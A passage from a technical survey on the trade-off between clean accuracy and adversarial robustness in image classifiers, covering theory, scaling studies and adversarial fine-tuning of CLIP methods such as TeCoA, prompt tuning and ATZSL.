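| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 reduced the boundary error by 11 points, but natural error rose by nearly half that amount. On MNIST, where the budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller because MNIST is an easier task.

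The decomposition holds for every classifier, so it can't show that reducing one error must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues showed this can happen with an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates every $\epsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. The trade-off is unavoidable in this example because the classes are too close together for a perturbation budget of $\epsilon$.

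### The shortage of training data

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for two classes with $d$ features, centred on the points $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, except when the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is very small and one example is again enough.

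A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt d$ comes from.

1. Multiply each training example by its label and average the results. This gives a vector of weights equal to $\theta$ plus noise.
2. To classify a new input, take its dot product with the weights. The useful part of the result is about $\theta^\top\theta=d$.
3. An attacker can reduce the result by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example the weights are mostly noise, so the reduction is roughly $\epsilon d\sigma$. For large $d$ this exceeds $d$, because $\sigma$ grows with $d$.
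4. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$ and the reduction becomes roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. This falls below $d$ once $n$ exceeds $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the robust error is close to 50%, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels, $\sqrt d$ is 388.

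This theorem is about robust accuracy and does not by itself explain a loss on clean images. A classifier with 99% robust accuracy must have at least 99% clean accuracy, so with enough data the conflict between the two practically disappears in this model. The theorem is consistent with a result on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network was almost perfectly accurate on attacked training images but only 47% accurate on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%.

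Raghunathan and colleagues linked the shortage of data to clean accuracy. They studied linear regression problems in which the correct answer is known to be both accurate and robust, and found that adding correctly labelled training examples could still make predictions worse. In one of their examples, there are three inputs, and the only training example is nonzero only in the third. The true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0, but the learning rule picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes both weights to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second away from 0, which was correct. If the first input has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With more varied training examples,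 the rule would find both true weights and the error would disappear.

Adversarial training also adds examples, and they may distort a model in the same way when data are scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed to correct this with robust self-training, which had already improved robustness in earlier work. One first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled images. One then trains a second classifier adversarially on both sets. For linear regression, they proved that this removes the loss on clean data entirely. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, it removed part of it:

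| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images helped ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is between methods that used them. On that basis, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training with PGD fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, and robust accuracy rose. At a smaller perturbation budget, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training that didn't use the extra images, whatever the number of labelled images.

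The effect of more labelled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and inferred that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. Both results may fit a single pattern in which the drop first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that found this pattern for weak attackers, with the drop eventually reaching zero. For strong attackers, whose perturbations can change the true label, the drop never disappears.

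### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes are farther apart than the stripes in the barcode example, which are so close together that no method could avoid the trade-off. Measured by the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The ratio was also about seven on MNIST, three on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 36 on a subset of ImageNet, where the budget was much smaller. These figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

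A robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the ratio is above two. If every possible image of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible image of another, a classifier can assign each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves a cat image by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from everything else, so the answer remains "cat". Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They also pointed out that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to separated classes, because it uses normal distributions, which are unbounded and therefore overlap.

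But the measured distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Two examples with hundreds of values will nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them, whether or not their classes overlap. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 900 weak features and a budget of 0.2, two examples with opposite labels are too close together only if they differ by no more than 0.4 in every feature. Each weak feature meets that condition with a probability of about 0.22, so the probability that all 900 do is $0.22^{900}$, which is effectively zero. Any sample of realistic size would pass the separation test, even though a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution can't have more than 19% robust accuracy.

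The classifier in the proof also requires access to every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample don't guarantee accuracy on the whole distribution, though they argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. They showed that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these particular images, but this doesn't establish whether one can learn a classifier that does as well on new images.

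Their experiments suggest that current methods struggle to generalize from the training images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced 99.8% accuracy on clean training images but 83.5% on clean test images, a difference of 16 points, compared with six for ordinary training. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalization. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images, less than three points above TRADES with dropout.

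Dropout raised clean accuracy much less on CIFAR-10, from 84.5% to 84.7% for the most robust version of TRADES. Ordinary training reaches about 94%. Better methods can recover some of the lost accuracy, but dropout recovered very little of it on this harder dataset.

### Newer theory and larger experiments

None of the three explanations has displaced the others. The loss of clean accuracy was still a key focus of adversarial training research in 2026, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. Recent theory has made it clearer when the loss is inherent, and large experiments have shown that robustness improves slowly with more data and computing power.

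The argument that the loss is inherent now applies more generally. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied models that learn a new two-class task from examples in their input. Adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy even with an unlimited number of training tasks and examples. This happens because the most accurate classifier on clean data and the most robust one weight features differently. If the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the most accurate classifier gives it a weight of $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, while the most robust one gives it $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget.

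Suppose that one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature is small but very reliable, so the best classifier for clean data weights it 20 times as heavily as the first. This classifier is 98.7% accurate on clean data, but an attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.54 reduces its accuracy to 0.5%. The classifier most robust to attacks of this size gives the second feature less than half the weight of the first. It is 69% accurate under attack and 86% accurate on clean data.

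If all the variances were equal, adding $\tau$ would scale every weight by the same factor, so both classifiers would give the same answers and there would be no trade-off. An inherent loss of clean accuracy therefore requires features that are reliable on clean data but small enough for an attacker to overwhelm. Kumano also tested transformers on photographs of classes absent from training. On one dataset, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

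*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) appears at first to support the opposite conclusion. Earlier theory by Nakkiran had attributed the trade-off to classifiers that are too simple, and this paper studies classifiers that can take any shape. It compares the best robust classifier with the best classifier for clean data. Their decision boundaries lie within a constant times $\epsilon$ of each other if the clean-data boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ if it can have corners. In both cases, the best robust classifier approaches the most accurate one as the budget $\epsilon$ shrinks.

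For images, however, this guarantee is weak. It limits the distance between the boundaries but not the number of images that fall between them, and in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to the number of features. The version for finite data also needs at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and a budget of 8/255, that number has nearly 7,000 digits. The theorem shows that robustness and accuracy can coexist under ideal conditions, which are far from those of actual training.

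Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 3.2%, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

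*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which some examples are hard because the feature that identifies their class is smaller than the attacker's budget. Training on more of these examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. More data can therefore make a classifier less robust if the added examples lead it to rely on features that an attacker can reverse.

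The most detailed evidence on how scale affects adversarial training comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of up to 316 million parameters on artificial images resembling CIFAR-10 and worked out how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. Their best model, trained on 300 million of these images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, three points above the previous record. At the time, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%.

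Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much data and computing power one adds. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed. This supports the view that current methods are inefficient, but the limit itself seems to exist because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. People shown attacked images that had fooled the best model often chose the wrong class too. From this small study, the researchers estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images.

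This weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument against an inherent trade-off, which was that accurate and robust classifiers must exist because people are both. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, people are apparently not fully robust either. Yang and colleagues could not have found this from the distances they measured, which were only between natural images. An attacker only has to turn a horse into something that looks more like a deer than a horse, not into an existing photograph of a deer.

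## Why the loss can be larger on unseen classes

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST tested each classifier on the classes it was trained on. A zero-shot classifier's resistance to attack must extend from the perturbed training images to new ones, and what it has learned about seen classes must also extend to unseen classes. The training set has no images of unseen classes, so training can't measure how well the model classifies them, with or without an attack.

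CLIP can recognise many classes before adversarial fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can reduce its accuracy on them. Fine-tuning on ImageNet changes how the image encoder represents every picture, but the training loss is computed over only 1,000 classes.

### Representation drift

Let $r_0(x)$ be the original CLIP embedding of a clean image, scaled to length 1, and let $r_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})$ be the fine-tuned model's embedding of the attacked image, scaled in the same way. Cui and colleagues call the difference between them visual representation drift:

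$$\Delta r=r_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})-r_0(x)$$

The drift combines the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the attack. The text encoder stays frozen, so the embedding $s(t)$ of a text $t$ doesn't move. The similarity of image and text is the dot product of their embeddings, and the drift therefore changes it by

$$s(t)^\top r_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})-s(t)^\top r_0(x)=s(t)^\top\Delta r$$

A drift at right angles to a text's embedding does not change the similarity to that text. For two texts $t_i$ and $t_j$, a drift $\Delta r$ changes the gap between their similarities by $(s(t_i)-s(t_j))^\top\Delta r$. *TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tracks this gap with a "logit margin", the similarity to the most confusing wrong class minus the similarity to the right one. The answer is wrong when the margin is positive.

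A drift in an image's embedding can ruin classification among unseen classes without affecting it among seen ones. For example, classes A and B are seen, and C and D are unseen. The image has the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and the drift is (0, 0, −0.6).

| Class | Text embedding | Similarity before | Change | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seen) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B (seen) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
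| C (unseen) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | **0.86** | −0.48 | 0.38 |
| D (unseen) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.22 | +0.48 | **0.70** |

If this is a training image of class A, the loss depends only on the similarities to A and B, so the drift doesn't change it. Suppose a test image of class C has the same embedding and drifts in the same way. When the candidate classes are C and D, the original model classifies the image as C by a wide margin, but the fine-tuned model classifies it as D.

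CLIP also rescales the drifted embedding to length 1, which the numbers don't reflect. Rescaling multiplies all of an image's similarities by the same factor, so it changes neither ranking, but it widens A's lead over B from 0.81 to 0.86. The training loss would therefore fall slightly, and training would favour the drift that causes the error.

### TeCoA

The standard method of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP is TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, designed it to make CLIP robust on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

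$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(r_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})^\top s(t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(r_\theta(x^{\text{adv}})^\top s(t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum runs over the texts of all the classes in the fine-tuning set.

*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, describes the change from standard adversarial training as a shift from classifying images correctly to aligning them correctly with texts. The loss is still ordinary cross-entropy, but the class vectors come from a different source. A new output layer trained on class labels would learn its own vectors, and the image embeddings could fit those vectors without staying aligned with the text encoder. TeCoA uses the frozen text embeddings as class vectors, so the embedding of an attacked picture of a horse has to stay close to that of "a photo of a horse". This gives the text for an unseen class some chance of remaining useful.

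Mao and colleagues compared losses with and without text, combining each with fine-tuning and with visual prompt tuning, which learns a small addition to the model's visual input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Visual prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning when the loss did not include text, but fine-tuning worked better when it did. This is probably because fine-tuning can change much more of the model, which does harm unless the texts keep the embeddings from shifting. Their approach raised robust accuracy by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

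However, text embeddings are not automatically good targets. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got poor results when they used the embeddings naively, and traced the problem to how similar the embeddings of different classes are.

The seen texts also can't hold the image embedding in place in every direction. At first sight, 1,000 classes should be enough. The embeddings in the CLIP model that most of these studies use have 512 dimensions, so the differences between 1,000 texts could cover all of them, and the perfectly invisible drift in the example would be impossible. But the loss responds very unevenly. Its gradient with respect to the image embedding $r$, ignoring the rescaling, is

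$$\nabla_r L=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,s(t_j)-s(t_y)\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. If an image shows a tiger and the model gives 90% to "tiger" and 10% to "tiger cat", the gradient is $0.1\,(s(t_{\text{tiger cat}})-s(t_{\text{tiger}}))/\tau$. A small drift then affects the loss only if it changes the gap between those two texts. The other 998 have no influence, although a drift could matter a great deal for telling two kinds of cake apart.

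For larger drifts, the curvature of the loss also matters. Cui and colleagues derived the curvature of a related loss, and the same formula applies to TeCoA's loss. They measured how evenly the curvature is spread across directions, on a scale where 1 means it is equal in every direction. The average was 0.026, as if the curvature were confined to about 13 of the 512 directions.

TeCoA causes large drift. Cui and colleagues measured it on 500 images from each of 15 datasets outside the fine-tuning data. For attacked images, the drift's squared length averaged 0.476, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the old and new embeddings, where 1 would mean no drift. For clean images the squared length was 0.444, so fine-tuning moves the embeddings a long way even without an attack. CLIP's low temperature magnifies even small changes in similarity, so drift of this size can matter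 a great deal.

Under attack, the TeCoA model kept 34.5% of the predictions that the original CLIP got right on clean images. AGFT, a later method that trains on the original model's own predictions, kept 45.0% despite a longer drift (0.613). This suggests that the direction of the drift matters as well as its length.

### What TeCoA costs on clean images

In a comparison on ImageNet and 15 other datasets at a budget of 2/255, Cui and colleagues report CLIP's clean accuracy before and after TeCoA.

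| Dataset | Original CLIP | After TeCoA | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used for fine-tuning) | 61.9% | 55.7% | 6.2 | 10% |
| Average of the 15 others | 65.9% | 48.8% | 17.1 | 26% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 88.7% | 82.9% | 5.8 | 7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 40.8% | 27.5% | 13.2 | 32% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, toys) | 66.3% | 49.3% | 17.0 | 26% |
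| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.7% | 19.6% | 24.1 | 55% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 58.6% | 25.3% | 33.3 | 57% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.5% | 41.8% | 41.7 | 50% |

The average loss on the other datasets was nearly three times the loss on ImageNet, as expected if the training loss misses much of the drift. The losses were largest on dishes and car models, which have few similar classes in ImageNet. The loss was small on Caltech101, whose objects often appear in ImageNet too.

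But new classes can't be the whole explanation for the 17-point loss. Some datasets also need finer detail than others, and some contain unfamiliar kinds of picture. The classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch all come from ImageNet, so they are all seen classes, and only the style of the pictures is new. The losses on these two datasets were still 17.0 and 13.2 points, about as much as the average across the 15 datasets.

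The 6.2-point loss on ImageNet is also a net figure. Training on labelled ImageNet images improves accuracy on ImageNet, which offsets part of the damage there but not on other datasets. Two other adversarial methods in the same comparison finished with more than 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet, well above the original CLIP.

Some of the accuracy lost on other datasets may come from fine-tuning itself. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, warn that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and hurt performance on unfamiliar data. Cui and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images, so their comparison can't show how large this effect is. Averaged over all 16 datasets, TeCoA lost 9.3 points of clean accuracy when they trained it with a perturbation budget of 1/255, 16.4 points at 2/255, 22.7 at 3/255 and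 28.2 at 4/255. The images and labels were the same each time, so the perturbations must account for the increase.

The training recipe matters too. The original TeCoA training used a two-step PGD attack and ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025, *Quality Text, Robust Vision*). Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024, *Robust CLIP*) retrained TeCoA with a ten-step attack and a different optimizer for two epochs, and their version did significantly better on ImageNet and other datasets. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs, like the original, so the loss might have been smaller with a better recipe.

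Schlarmann and colleagues also compared their TeCoA model with one they had fine-tuned without labels, at the same perturbation budget of 1/255, by keeping the embeddings of attacked images close to the original ones. This model did worse than TeCoA on ImageNet. On other datasets, it was slightly less robust, but its clean accuracy was much higher and close to the original CLIP's. The researchers trained both models on adversarial images, so much of TeCoA's loss of accuracy on other datasets must come from its objective, which rewards only distinctions between ImageNet classes.

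### Trained and new classes from the same dataset

A cleaner test is to split one dataset's classes into two groups, train on one group and evaluate on both, so that all the images have the same source and style. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for adversarial prompt tuning on 11 datasets.

Prompt tuning replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors that the model learns. APT, the method of Li, Guan and colleagues, trains these vectors on adversarial images and leaves both encoders frozen. Chen and colleagues gave it 16 images of each seen class. They started from a CLIP model that had already been through TeCoA, and attacked the result with 100 steps of PGD. These are the averages over the 11 datasets:

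| Budget | Prompt | Seen, clean | Seen, robust | Unseen, clean | Unseen, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Handwritten | 54.4% | 40.1% | 55.6% | 41.6% |
| 1/255 | APT | 71.5% | 55.3% | 44.0% | 31.7% |
| 4/255 | Handwritten | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| 4/255 | APT | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |

With the handwritten prompt, the seen and unseen classes were about equally difficult. Tuning at 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 14 points on the seen classes and lowered it by 12 on the unseen classes. Clean accuracy on unseen classes fell in all 11 datasets at both budgets. The drop was especially large for satellite images at 4/255, where clean accuracy rose from 48.2% to 81.8% on seen classes and fell from 30.9% to 12.0% on unseen classes.

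Two of the published figures need correcting, though neither changes the conclusion. The 59.5% accuracy reported for the handwritten prompt on the seen classes of Food101 at 4/255 is probably too high, because it exceeds the 55.2% of the model trained at 1/255, which was more accurate on the seen classes of every other dataset. A lower value would make the gain from tuning larger. In a separate test with AutoAttack on ten of the datasets, the printed averages seem to have been calculated by dividing the total by eleven instead of ten. The corrected averages show robust accuracy on unseen classes falling from about 14.5% to 9.4%, so the decline is not specific to PGD.

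Tuning changes the text embeddings but not the embeddings of clean images, because the image encoder is frozen here. If tuning shifts a text embedding by $\Delta s$, its similarity to an image embedding $r$ changes by $r^\top\Delta s$. The learned vectors are part of every class's text, so tuning also shifts the text embeddings of unseen classes, and there are no training images of those classes to check whether the shift is good.

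Chen and colleagues tested a modified method, ADAPT, which includes a penalty that keeps the tuned texts close to the handwritten ones. On unseen classes at 4/255, it reached 39.0% clean and 15.7% robust accuracy, still slightly below the handwritten prompt. Removing the penalty lowered clean accuracy to 34.1%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. This supports the idea that much of the loss comes from the texts moving away from the handwritten ones during tuning.

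It is less clear how much of the loss is due to adversarial images. Tuning a prompt on clean images of a few classes could also make it worse for other classes, and the study reports no control for this. Training curves on Caltech101 give some evidence of a failure specific to robustness. The gap between the loss on attacked images and on clean ones stayed nearly constant during training for seen classes but kept growing for unseen classes. Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting", to distinguish it from ordinary overfitting in adversarial training, where the loss rises on new images of the same classes.

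The average accuracies at 4/255 only partly fit this description. With tuning, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose from 33% to 47% on seen classes but fell from 38% to 36% on unseen classes. The extra robustness did not transfer to unseen classes, but most of the loss on those classes came from lower accuracy on clean images.

Chen and colleagues attribute the larger loss to shortcuts, which are features that separate the seen classes well but mean nothing for other classes. Their example has two groups of points, birds and non-birds, each point described by two numbers. In the seen classes, birds cluster around (1.5, 3.0) and non-birds around (−1.5, −3.0). In the unseen classes, the second number switches sign, so birds are at (1.5, −3.0) and non-birds at (−1.5, 3.0). A classifier tuned on attacked points from the seen classes relied mainly on the second number, because it separates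 the groups more widely, and its robust accuracy on the unseen classes was 0%.

Ordinary training would also fail in this example. The best linear classifier for the clean points gives the second number twice the weight of the first, which is enough to misclassify typical points of the unseen classes. If an attacker can change each number by up to 1, the effective strength of the first number falls to 0.5 and that of the second to 2, so the most robust classifier gives the second four times the weight. Adversarial training therefore relies even more on the feature that separates the seen classes most widely. This helps on unseen classes if the feature is meaningful there but otherwise hurts, and the example guarantees harm by reversing the feature's sign.

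Chen and colleagues looked for a similar division in real CLIP embeddings of texture pictures. They adversarially trained a matrix on the seen classes to pick out the useful part of each embedding. This part did better on the seen classes, while the remainder did better on the unseen ones. The result is consistent with shortcuts, but any matrix fitted to the seen classes would probably produce something similar.

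Overfitting was much milder when the prompt was trained on more classes. Chen and colleagues tuned APT on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 4/255 and tested it on the ten other datasets. Average clean accuracy fell only from 33.0% to 31.5%, and robust accuracy rose slightly, from 10.9% to 11.7%. With more seen texts, the tuned texts can move in fewer directions without affecting the loss. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the underlying model had already been adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet and the prompt was trained for fewer epochs there.

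### When adversarial training helps with new classes

Adversarial images don't always harm unseen classes. In *Zero-Shot Learning by Harnessing Adversarial Samples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used them to improve an attribute model. Their method, HAS, generates perturbed images of seen classes and trains on both the perturbed and clean images. The next table gives the clean accuracy on unseen classes in the standard setting.

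| Training | CUB | AWA2 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 75.6% | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| With plain adversarial images | 74.3% | 68.6% | 59.2% |
| With HAS images | 76.5% | 71.4% | 63.2% |

Plain adversarial images, which target only the classification loss, reduced accuracy on all three datasets. HAS images increased it by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The harmonic mean in the generalized setting followed the same pattern.

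As Chen and colleagues describe it, HAS perturbs an image to make it resemble other classes while the model still classifies it correctly, whereas an attack perturbs it to cause a misclassification. Their printed update rule has the opposite sign from what this description requires, and would raise the classification loss. A further term weakens the model's response in the regions where it detects each attribute, so that it learns to use more of the image. HAS also penalizes the squared distance between the model's features for the perturbed and original images.

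That last penalty seems essential, because without it every version tested did worse than training on clean images alone. Adding it to the version that makes images resemble other classes raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.0% on CUB, from 68.5% to 71.2% on AWA2 and from 60.1% to 62.9% on SUN. The penalty may be needed because attribute models are unusually sensitive to altered images. If an alteration changes the apparent colour of a bird's breast, the training image no longer matches the attributes of its class. Ordinary ways of varying training images often did far more damage than plain adversarial images. For example, random cropping reduced accuracy on SUN from 61.6% to 36.1% in a version of the model that used smaller images.

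All these accuracies are for clean images, and Chen and colleagues did not test their model under attack. Their results show that training on mild, carefully limited perturbations can improve transfer. But a model trained on images it already classifies correctly may not have learned to resist an attacker who looks for the worst perturbation.

Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared networks trained on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. They adapted both kinds to 12 other classification tasks, and to detecting and segmenting objects. The robust networks consistently matched or outperformed the ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

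Unlike zero-shot classification, this kind of transfer uses labelled images of the new classes, so drift does little harm because the classifier can learn where the embeddings are now. Suppose that in the earlier example, images of class C start at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and images of class D at (0.9, 0.1, −0.4). A drift of −0.6 in the third number changes it to −0.2 for C and −1.0 for D. The fixed texts put the boundary between the classes at 0, so the zero-shot model assigns both groups to D. But the groups are as far apart as before, and a few labelled images would be enough to move the boundary to −0.6 and separate them perfectly.

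## One training objective for clean and adversarial images

TeCoA trains only on attacked images, so its loss doesn't directly reward correct answers on clean ones. *ATZSL*, a 2019 preprint by Xingxing Zhang and four co-authors that IEEE Transactions on Multimedia published in 2024, trains attribute models on both kinds of image. Its objective adds a clean loss and an adversarial loss with fixed weights. These weights don't specify how much clean accuracy the model must keep, and some later methods set an explicit limit instead.

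### The objective

For an image $x$, ATZSL's network computes a relation score for every seen class, and softmax with a temperature of 1 turns the scores into probabilities. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network and $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the right class $y$, the loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta,x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$$

The preprint's formula lacks the minus sign, which must be a misprint. With the sign, a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Without it, the losses would be −0.11 and −2.30, so training would favour the second model, and the attacker would look for perturbations that help the classifier.

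The full objective combines the loss on each clean image with the worst loss within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha=0$ gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The effect of values in between is easier to see after rearranging the sum:

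$$\alpha L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)\,(L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}})$$

The difference in the last brackets is never negative, because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. The clean loss therefore always has full weight, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra loss from the attack.

The researchers chose $\alpha=0.5$ using validation classes held out from training (13 of the 40 seen classes in AWA2 and 50 of the 150 in CUB), so they could consider transfer to new classes when setting the weight. The loss doesn't measure this transfer because it covers only seen classes.

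### The algorithm

Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ at random between 0 and 4, on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Perturb the image with $N$ steps of PGD, each of which changes every pixel value by $1.25\,\epsilon/N$ before the projection back into the budget.
3. Add the clean loss and the loss on the perturbed image, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and update $\theta$ with Adam, a standard optimizer.

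If $\epsilon$ is 2.4 and $N$ is 3, for example, each step changes a pixel value by 1. A value that starts at 100 and rises at every step goes to 101, 102 and 103, and the projection then returns it to 102.4. *ATZSL* gives $N$ as three in its list of settings but as nine in its discussion of computation.

The budgets come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, cut off at 0 and 4. They average about 1.4, and fewer than one in ten exceeds 3. The objective has a single fixed budget, but the algorithm in effect minimizes an average over many budgets, most of them well below the maximum.

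### What Danskin's theorem allows

Step 3 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$ and would change along with it. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Let $G(\theta)$ be the worst loss on an image over all perturbations $\delta$ within the budget. In the form that Cevher (2023), in *Lecture 11*, gives, the theorem requires the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to exist everywhere and to vary continuously. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ then gives the worst loss,

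$$\nabla G(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

A small change in $\theta$ shifts the worst perturbation, but to a first approximation this shift does not affect the loss. If the worst perturbation is inside the allowed range, the loss is flat there, and if it is on the edge, the loss could increase only if the perturbation moved outside the range. A training program can therefore find the worst perturbation first and then differentiate as if it were a constant.

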